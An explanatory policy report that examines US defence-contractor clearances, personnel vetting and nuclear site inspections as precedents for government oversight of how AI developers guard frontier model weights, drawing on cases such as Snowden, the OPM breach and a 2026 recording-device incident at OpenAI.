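# Security inspections of defence contractors and nuclear sites as precedents for guarding AI model weights

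## What is being guarded, and what an inspection can show

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Most companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, keep those files private. Weight security means the measures that stop others from stealing or tampering with the weights.

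Governments have a stake in how well those measures work, and they have long experience of checking how organisations guard other dangerous things. The United States inspects companies that hold classified information, and countries with nuclear industries inspect the sites that hold nuclear material. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied American versions of both regimes, along with five other regimes, for lessons about AI developers. The comparison is appealing because in each case an organisation holds something that a hostile state may want, and outsiders bear much of the harm if it gets out.

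### Weights, and why a state would steal them

A model acquires its weights in training, a long computation over a very large body of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those models and prices are old, but the gap matters because a thief pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights.

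Theft also removes the developer's controls. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when a thief runs a stolen copy on other computers. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model, which its developer has deliberately published, can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour. The same is true of a stolen copy. A state that stole a frontier model's weights could use the model for cyber operations, for example, and the developer could not see or stop it.

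Governments already treat such models as strategic goods. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that China's commerce ministry has drafted restrictions on the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means querying a model repeatedly to build another that imitates it (GovExec, 2026). US security agencies later attributed such campaigns to six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is evidence of a motive to steal weights, but it doesn't require access to them, so rivals could distil a company's model even if its weights were perfectly guarded.

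Few cases of lost frontier weights are publicly known. In 2024, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both were public leaks, not espionage.

Weights are suited to guarding because a frontier model takes up terabytes and a developer can keep the file on a small number of servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

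### Why a developer's word is not enough

An outsider can learn little from a developer's statement that its weights are safe, because copying leaves the original in place and the company itself may not know of a theft. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who remain inside a network, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public.

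So the most a company can honestly say is that it has seen no sign of theft. After a recording device turned up in one of its meeting rooms in 2026, OpenAI said it had no current indication that the engineer under suspicion had unlawfully accessed model weights, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which relays a report by Vox. That may well be true, but its value as evidence depends on how thoroughly the company looked and how good its logs are, and outsiders know neither.

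Publishing the evidence is a difficult remedy because a detailed account of the defences helps attackers. Developers also lack a common standard. Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a variety of standards and set different thresholds for when stronger security becomes necessary. Two developers could therefore both report that they meet their own commitments and mean quite different things. Companies in a race may also see security as something that slows them down, and former employees of leading developers have described a lax approach to it.

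### The two regimes

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) protects classified information held by private companies. A presidential order created it in 1993 to replace separate programmes run by individual agencies. The rules are in its operating manual, the NISPOM, which is a federal regulation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), does most of the checking. DCSA acts for that department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of American classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors. In fiscal year 2025 it carried out more than 4,600 inspections, which it calls security reviews. Companies join the programme voluntarily because they want the contracts, so the government can put pressure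 on them by withholding the work and the classified information that goes with it.

An operator needs a licence to run a nuclear site, and the state is responsible for ensuring that the site can resist theft and sabotage, a task known as physical protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes guidance for states on physical protection, but national regulators enforce the rules. The regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in the United Kingdom and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. According to Mitch and colleagues, the American regulator requires licensees to report performance indicators and security events, and focuses its inspections on licensees with recurring or serious events. The IAEA also inspects nuclear sites, but its inspections are for safeguards, which means verifying that the state has not diverted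 material to weapons. They do not assess whether the site is protected against theft.

The same authors caution that nuclear regulation addresses a danger people understand fairly well, whereas little precedent shows how a security lapse at an AI company would cause serious harm to society. How persuasive the nuclear comparison is therefore depends partly on how dangerous one thinks the models are.

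### What counts as an inspection

An inspection is a check in which officials, or people acting for them, go to where the asset is, examine the protections for themselves against a standard set by the state, and can impose a consequence if they find a failure. Four questions separate it from its neighbours.

| | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What does the checker see? | What follows a failure? |
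|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | The state | Officials or their agents | The site, the staff, the systems and the records | Orders to fix the fault, penalties, loss of a licence or contract |
| **Audit** | The state, an industry body or a customer | An outside assessor, often one the company pays | Mostly records, with samples of actual practice | A written finding; any sanction comes from whoever relies on it |
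| **Accreditation** | The body that grants the status | That body, or assessors it approves | Evidence the company submits at entry and renewal, sometimes with a visit | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the status |
| **Self-attestation** | Whoever asks for the signature | The company | Whatever the company chooses to look at | Often nothing, until a breach or an outside check exposes the error |

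People use these terms more loosely than the table does. Mitch and colleagues, for instance, count a government inspector's site visit as a kind of audit. Real regimes also combine the types. Under the NISP, a company first obtains a status (the facility clearance), then undergoes periodic inspections, and between those inspections it inspects itself and certifies the result.

Who checks compliance matters a good deal in practice. The US health department at first relied mainly on self-assessment to enforce HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. When it began to audit a sample of organisations on its own initiative, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Defense Department contractors also vouched for their own cybersecurity. Audits of a sample in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known software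 flaws, and the department went on to require independent assessments of many contractors. Mitch and colleagues, who recount both cases, conclude that self-attestation alone does not secure compliance. Neither case involved AI, but the weakness is in self-assessment itself, because a company that has misread a rule, or skimped on it, will usually repeat the mistake when it assesses its own compliance.

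As of mid-November 2026 there is no public sign that any government routinely inspects how AI developers guard their weights. In the nearest American arrangements, officials study the model and, as far as public accounts show, do not visit the data centre or ask who can copy the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, evaluates unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the major US developers, and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models before release, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *License to model* (2026). Also in June, the president told agencies to help "willing" companies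 through security partnerships, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration had not published its framework for AI models by mid-October, as Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so outsiders cannot rule out that it contains terms on weight security.

### Following the rules and stopping the attacker

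This section uses an invented company, the example developer, to show what an inspector could and could not learn. Its numbers are also invented. It employs 3,000 people, of whom 200 can read the weights of its best model. The weight file is 2 terabytes. The company runs the model in two data centres it owns and one it rents.

An inspector who visited the example developer could establish with some confidence whether it follows its rules. If the rules allow only people on an approved list to read the weights, she could compare the list with the permissions on the servers. If they forbid the file from leaving the three data centres, she could look for stray copies, though at the rented site she would also need the landlord's cooperation.

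Complying with the rules does not show that an attacker would be stopped. Even if all 200 people are on the approved list, a foreign intelligence service needs only one of them to take a bribe or lose a password. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, 2 terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy. If the hardware capped the outgoing flow at a thousandth of that speed, the same theft would take six months. Inspectors whose rules don't cover outgoing flow would rate both set-ups the same.

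People usually describe attackers of increasing skill using the five security levels RAND published in 2024. Each level is defined by what a system can probably stop: amateurs at SL1, professional opportunists at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations of leading state hacking groups at SL4, and most top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and RAND judged that year that nobody could yet reach SL5.

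The levels are thus claims about outcomes. Under each one RAND also lists measures, such as approval by more than one person for sensitive access at SL3 and hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. An inspector could check for these measures, but RAND warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 list would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, which would mean removing most of the 200 people who have it at the example developer, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

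An inspector therefore learns more from finding a failure than from finding full compliance. If she finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, she knows the company is insecure, because a thief can take that copy and ignore every other defence. If she finds every measure in place, she knows that the easy routes are closed, but little about whether a patient state could still steal the weights. A company may also aim only to pass the inspection. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that they are safe once they have ticked everything.

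Direct evidence that security works requires someone to attack it. RAND's SL4 measures include attempts to extract the weights, and some nuclear regulators test guards with mock assaults. How informative such a test is depends on the attacking team's skill, and a failed attack shows only that people with that skill could not succeed by the route they tried.

Public data on the existing regimes mostly measures compliance. According to GAO, DCSA documented 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025 and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. A violation is a failure to follow the manual that could reasonably lead to the loss of classified information, and a vulnerability is a weakness in a contractor's security programme that someone could exploit. Neither figure measures how many thefts occurred or were prevented. Mitch and colleagues studied seven regimes and could not say which approach protects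 best, because so little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are.

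## How a company becomes eligible to hold classified information

Before a contractor can see any classified information, the government must find the company eligible for access, a decision called a facility clearance. Despite its name, the clearance applies to the company, and storing classified information in a particular building requires separate approval. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the procedure.

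### From a sponsor to a contract

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency that wants its work, or a cleared contractor, must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Sponsorship can come as early as the bidding stage if bidders have to read classified documents. The rule limits how many companies hold secrets, but it also means that an AI developer with no classified work could not ask DCSA for a clearance to reassure the public that its weights are secure.

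The sponsored company then sends in its corporate documents and names the people responsible for security. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility. The facility security officer runs the security programme, and a third official runs the programme against insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their access. All three need personal clearances, which involve a government investigation. The government may also ask for clearances for other senior managers, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information, so a cleared company can have directors who have not been vetted.

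The company declares its foreign interests on form SF 328, and DCSA assesses any that could give a foreigner influence over it. To be eligible, the company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It also needs enough cleared staff to run its security. The government can refuse a company that meets these conditions if it judges the company an unacceptable risk to national security. It can also grant an interim clearance while investigations continue.

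Paperwork alone stops many applicants, at least temporarily. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article by Jones on a job board for cleared workers, reports that DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 per cent of them as incomplete. DCSA gives no estimate of how long an application takes. The figures are second-hand, but they fit a process that mostly examines who owns and runs the company. None of the conditions for eligibility requires a company to show that it could keep out a skilled thief.

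The agency attaches a document to the contract, usually a form called the DD 254, that identifies which elements of the work are classified. The company can challenge a classification, but must protect the information while the challenge is pending. When the contract ends, the company must return the government's material, although it may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects.

A rule on model weights would need something like the DD 254. A developer has many files that might be useful to a thief, including half-trained versions of a model, compressed copies and variants tuned for particular customers. Unless someone specifies which of them the rule covers, the developer and its inspector could disagree about what must be protected.

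### Storing secrets, or seeing them elsewhere

A clearance allows a company's staff to see classified information, but the company may store that information only if DCSA has also approved its safeguards, such as safes, vaults and alarmed rooms. A company with this approval is called a "possessing" facility. Staff of a "non-possessing" facility see classified information elsewhere, for example at a military base or another contractor's site. The company still needs a clearance and a security officer because its employees know classified information.

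AI developers often keep weights on servers that belong to someone else. In NISP terms, the cloud provider would be the possessing facility, and the developer's staff would access the weights remotely. The NISP requires a main contractor to hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see classified information. A scheme for weights that followed this precedent would cover both the developer and the cloud provider.

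### Foreign ownership, control or influence

An owner can extract a company's secrets by appointing a compliant manager, and a lender can do so by threatening to call in a debt. The NISPOM covers this danger under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide issues affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract.

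The test is whether a foreign interest has power over the company, even if it has never used it. That power may come from shares, a contract or a say in who joins the board. DCSA considers several factors together, including any record of espionage against the United States, the sensitivity of the information and whether a foreign government owns or controls the investor. It may therefore treat two investors with identical stakes differently if they come from different countries.

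If the influence comes from something other than ownership, the company might repay a loan, find domestic customers or separate the division that does classified work. The table lists the standard remedies for foreign ownership, from mildest to strictest.

| Remedy | When it applies | What changes at the company | What the foreign owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board resolution** | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a board seat | The board identifies the owner and its shares, and certifies each year that it can keep the owner away from classified information | No voting rights; the resolution only confirms that the owner gets no classified information |
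| **Security control agreement** | The owner is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen with no previous ties to the company or the owner joins the board as an outside director | No votes and no seats, but its representative now sits beside an outside director |
| **Special security agreement** | The owner effectively controls the company | Outside directors join the board, and the company adopts agreed security procedures | Its majority on the board, though it keeps a direct voice in the business |
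| **Proxy agreement** | The owner effectively controls the company | Cleared US citizens, approved by the government, vote the owner's shares and sit on the board | Its votes and almost all say in management |
| **Voting trust** | The owner effectively controls the company | Cleared US citizens become trustees and hold the shares | Its votes, most of its say in management and legal title to the shares |

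Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner still receives the economic benefit of its investment and may keep the right to approve a few decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company's assets. DCSA notes in *Mitigation Agreements* that it can adapt the standard forms to each business.

An owner might give up control through a proxy agreement or voting trust, the heaviest remedies, because they give the company the widest access and let it compete for more work. A company under a special security agreement generally needs a further government finding, called a national interest determination, before it can see the most sensitive categories of information, including Top Secret. Companies under a proxy agreement or voting trust do not need this finding.

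Every remedy stricter than a board resolution also requires continuing supervision. The company must set up a permanent board security committee of cleared directors and write a plan for keeping foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year, and the committee's chair files an annual report that must describe any breach of the agreement.

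Much of this could apply to model weights. A regulator could ask whether any foreign interest has the power to make a developer expose its weights, and could require outside directors or a security committee if one did. But these remedies only restrain people who act through the company's own decisions, so they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking the servers or bribing an engineer.

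### AI developers that already do classified work

The NISPOM forbids contractors from using their clearances for advertising, though they may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Perhaps for this reason, much of the public evidence about AI developers' clearances comes from job advertisements and a lawsuit.

There is firm evidence that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been granted a facility clearance. According to Chambers' legal commentary *The Department's War with Anthropic*, a federal court noted in March 2026 that the government had granted the company a Top Secret clearance. An Anthropic job advertisement also mentions a team that "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances". US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the contractor Palantir, according to the court's ruling, which is reproduced in *Anthropic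 vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025.

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models in the Defense Department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, with cleared OpenAI engineers helping the government.

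Neither account mentions a facility clearance, but OpenAI very probably has one, because a contractor can give its employees access only up to the level of its own clearance. The duties in OpenAI's job notice *Personnel Security Specialist* also include keeping records in NISS, the government's database of cleared facilities, and supporting self-inspections. Another notice, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, asks for expert knowledge of the NISPOM and help with federal inspections.

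Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a Defense Department agreement in 2025 worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A company can hold such an agreement without having a clearance, because it can do unclassified work or reach classified networks through a partner.

### Losing a clearance

The government can invalidate a clearance, which in effect suspends it. The company then cannot bid for or receive new classified contracts, but it can continue its existing ones if the agencies concerned agree. Revocation, which is more serious, applies when a company cannot or will not protect classified information, or cannot comply with the rules. The company must then return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. If a company gains a foreign investor, its clearance can stay in force while it negotiates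 a remedy in good faith, as long as no classified information appears to be at risk.

The NISPOM's provisions on facility clearances set no fines, so the threat to a company is lost business. A defence manufacturer that loses its clearance can no longer take classified work from the government or from other contractors, and that work may be most of its income. The threat is weaker for a company that sells mainly to the public. Suppose the example developer earns $10 billion a year, of which $200 million comes from classified contracts. Losing its clearance would cost it 2 per cent of its revenue, which could be less than the cost of securing its weights properly.

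Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department is a useful test of this kind of pressure, although it did not concern a security failure. The company refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that military contractors could do no business with it. Anthropic said in its complaint that hundreds of millions of dollars in near-term revenue were at risk, and that its staff still had their security clearances.

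Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favour on 26 March. She wrote that the record strongly suggested the official reasons were a pretext for "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A parallel case was continuing in Washington (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026).

The case suggests that the government can hurt a large AI developer through its contracts. But the most damaging threat was to Anthropic's dealings with other companies, and revoking a clearance would not affect dealings outside classified work. The case also gives developers a reason to distrust a scheme that relies on contracts, since officials could use the same pressure in disputes unrelated to security. The government, in turn, depends on developers. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, and an agency that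 relies on a model will hesitate to cut off its supplier.

When the government revokes a contractor's clearance, it can also demand its secrets back, because they belonged to it to begin with. This advantage would not carry over to weights, which the developer makes and owns. If the example developer lost its clearance, the 2-terabyte file would remain on its servers, and the same 200 people could still read it.

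### What a clearance would do for the example developer

Suppose a foreign sovereign fund, an investment fund owned by a government, holds 8 per cent of the example developer and can appoint one of its nine directors. Suppose also that the rented data centre is abroad, and that an American agency now sponsors the developer for a classified contract.

The likely remedy is a security control agreement, because the fund has a board seat but no control. If it had no right to a seat, a board resolution might be enough, as in DCSA's example of a British investor who owns 10 per cent of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director. But a right to veto the board's decisions could call for a stricter remedy, as lawyers explain in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation Commercial Space Era*. DCSA would also consider that a state owns the investor, and which state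 it is.

Under the agreement, the fund would keep its shares and its director. The developer would add an outside director and a security committee, and the fund's director would learn nothing secret about the classified contract. That director could still vote on a proposal to store weights in the fund's home country, because the agreement protects only classified information and the weights are not classified. Other laws might apply. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, can review some minority investments in a separate process.

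The clearance would not cover the rented data centre, because only companies located in the United States or its territories are eligible. The developer could do its classified work in the United States and keep serving ordinary customers from abroad. If the fund also owned the data centre, DCSA could demand a plan to separate the data centre's networks from the developer's, but the plan would be meant to keep classified information from the fund.

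These gaps arise because the NISPOM allows only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, to be classified. Weights that a developer trains with its own money for its own customers do not ordinarily qualify, so the company's clearance imposes no duty to protect them. Of the 200 people who can read the weights, only those who also work on the classified contract would need personal clearances. Whether the government could bring the weights within the rule is a separate legal question.

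The same limit applies after a break-in. Under the NISPOM, cleared defence contractors must give Defense Department investigators access to equipment for forensic analysis, but only to determine whether information created by or for the department left the network. If intruders copied only the commercial weights, this provision would not entitle the department to investigate how.

A clearance can still protect some weights indirectly. If the developer installs its model on a classified network, that network's defences protect the copy there. But if the same weights are also stored in commercial data centres, a thief can target those copies instead.

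## How people are vetted, and how vetting has failed

A facility clearance makes a company eligible for classified work, but each employee who will see classified information also needs a personal clearance. The employer can nominate someone for a clearance, but the government decides whether to grant it.

### The personal clearance

The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire, for decades the Standard Form 86. It covers the applicant's homes, jobs and schools over the past ten years, as well as foreign relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators then check the answers. For a Secret clearance they mostly search criminal, credit and employment records, and for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people such as colleagues and neighbours.

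An official called an adjudicator weighs the results under 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in 2017. The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive as the government's Security Executive Agent, a role listed in ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024). The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. An applicant can usually answer a concern with mitigating facts. Debts from a medical emergency count less against an applicant than gambling debts. The adjudicator must refuse the applicant if doubt remains.

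In late 2024, a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months from start to finish, and a Secret clearance took between four and five, according to DCSA's figures. Waits rise and fall with the backlog, so these figures are a rough guide for developers.

A person with a clearance may see a particular document only if whoever holds the information also decides that she requires it for an official task, a separate test called need-to-know. Likewise, an engineer should have access to model weights only if vetting has found her trustworthy and her work requires her to read the file.

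The government used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, depending on their clearance. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert DCSA to an arrest or a sudden debt. Cleared people must also report certain events, such as foreign travel. The automated checks shorten the time a recorded problem can go unnoticed, but they can't detect a change of mind that leaves no record.

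The United States already vets people for reasons other than access to classified information. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) sets rules for deciding who may have access to classified information, special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or both. The government also vets people for "public trust" positions, which, according to RAND, require no access to secrets but carry enough responsibility that misconduct could harm government operations. A rule could likewise require vetting for people with access to AI model weights without classifying the weights.

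Copying the clearance system would have a large drawback for AI developers, because ordinarily only US citizens can hold a clearance. The NISPOM lets the government grant non-citizens a limited authorisation in rare cases, when they have a skill it urgently needs and cannot find in a cleared citizen.

### What went wrong in four cases

Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied a vast number of National Security Agency (NSA) documents, many of which he gave to journalists in 2013. He was then a contractor in Hawaii and had worked as a system administrator, a job that gives wide access to networks. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told senators that Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation might have had problems. But Snowden said he acted to expose mass surveillance, and closer checks of his debts and foreign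 contacts would not necessarily have revealed that motive.

The clearer failure was that one person could copy so much without a colleague's help. The NSA's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90 per cent. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. If an AI developer promises such a cut, an inspector should therefore ask for the access lists from before and after it.

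Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who worked in information technology, held a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents to an online chat group and was arrested in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. Prosecutors said his high school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, so the government arguably should have refused him a clearance.

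His unit also had later and better warnings. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some of them had failed to report all they knew to security officials. He kept his access, and he could ignore the need-to-know rule because the computers still showed him the documents.

USIS was a private firm that carried out background investigations for the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The Justice Department alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS released at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 per cent of its cases in the period, as complete without the quality review its contract required. In 2015 the firm and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million in payments that they claimed OPM owed them. The settlement did not establish liability, and the unreviewed investigations were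 not necessarily wrong. But the government paid USIS for finished cases and relied on it to confirm that they were finished. An AI developer that hired a vetting company on similar terms would give it the same incentive to skip reviews.

In the fourth case, the government failed to protect the information that vetting had gathered. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including applicants' spouses and partners, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The Director of National Intelligence called China the leading suspect, but China denied responsibility. The files recorded debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. An AI developer that vetted all its staff as thoroughly would hold similar files, and would have to guard both those files and the weights.

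### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*, footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, near the room several times, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

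The charge is narrower than much of the publicity suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out that the indictment of 27 October accuses him of intercepting oral communications, not of economic espionage or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In a later filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), the lawyer argued that his client "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and added that he gave investigators access to his phone.

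In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But on 23 November they wrote that his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI, many of which discussed "what may be trade secrets". The next day a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody and were due to argue the request on 3 December. The trial is set for January.

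It is hard to say whether vetting would have made a difference. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020 and has travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project. An adjudicator would have examined all this under the guideline on foreign influence. But frequent trips home and job offers from there are ordinary for a successful immigrant, and neither is an offence. He would normally have been ineligible for a formal clearance anyway because he was not yet a citizen, though his lawyers say he soon would have been.

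Tighter control of the weights would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room either. OpenAI said it saw no sign of improper access to its weights, source code or customer data. According to the public account, staff found the device in the room.

### How much employees can reach

In a November Reuters article carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They said some employees had warned senior leaders and the board about security, and had come away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

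OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository does not contain model weights. If that is right, the report describes a failure to apply need-to-know to code and research, but doesn't establish that too many people can read the weights. The number of people who can read them is not public.

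Reuters also described an attack that vetting could not have prevented, because outsiders carried it out through employees' accounts. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and used them to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Limiting what each account can reach reduces the harm whether an employee or an intruder is using it.

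AI developers have begun to hire counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for such roles in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and that OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. OpenAI's training warns employees about strangers who befriend them at playgrounds and agents who offer sex or romance. But a company's security team works for the people it may need to investigate. "Security teams don't have a veto," a recruiter of security chiefs says in The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Under the NISP, by contrast, the government can refuse a clearance to the head of a contractor.

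### Graded vetting and foreign researchers

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026), Khawam and Schnabel propose a way to vet AI staff without shutting out foreigners. They start from American export law. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the law counts this as exporting it to the employee's home country, even if the employee works in the United States. Defence, aerospace and semiconductor companies have long dealt with this rule through technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects these plans to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

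AI developers would have to adapt the plans, because an internal model can produce controlled information on request. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored files. Khawam and Schnabel want AI developers to instead log what employees ask the model and what it answers.

The depth of vetting would depend on the harm a person's access could cause. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also have their "substantive contacts" with certain countries reviewed, such as regular travel and continuing business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would need something close to a security clearance. They would complete a detailed questionnaire, be judged under guidelines adapted from SEAD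 4 and be vetted continuously.

Their main argument against a ban on foreign staff is that the United States would lose the people who gave it its lead in AI. They cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China actively recruits such people. The 70 per cent includes naturalised citizens, who can hold clearances, and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share. It would still exclude many, and it would not protect against Americans such as Snowden and Teixeira.

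Screening individuals for foreign ties is fairer than a ban but still leads to mistakes. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026). The same article describes a Pentagon office with two people overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon now plans to automate some of the screening. David Cattler, a former head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, told Military Times that such tools can find patterns but that human analysts must judge context and intent.

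Californian law is another obstacle, since most leading developers have their headquarters there. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer commissions an investigative report on an employee from an outside firm. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the subject of a counterintelligence assessment should not see it. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that developers could use the vetting help offered in the president's June 2026 memorandum, with the government holding the sensitive information and sending the developer only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined roles.

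Under either remedy, an engineer who loses her job over a mistaken report could no longer read it and correct the error. If Congress adopts either remedy, it should provide an independent appeal, since people refused a government clearance already have one.

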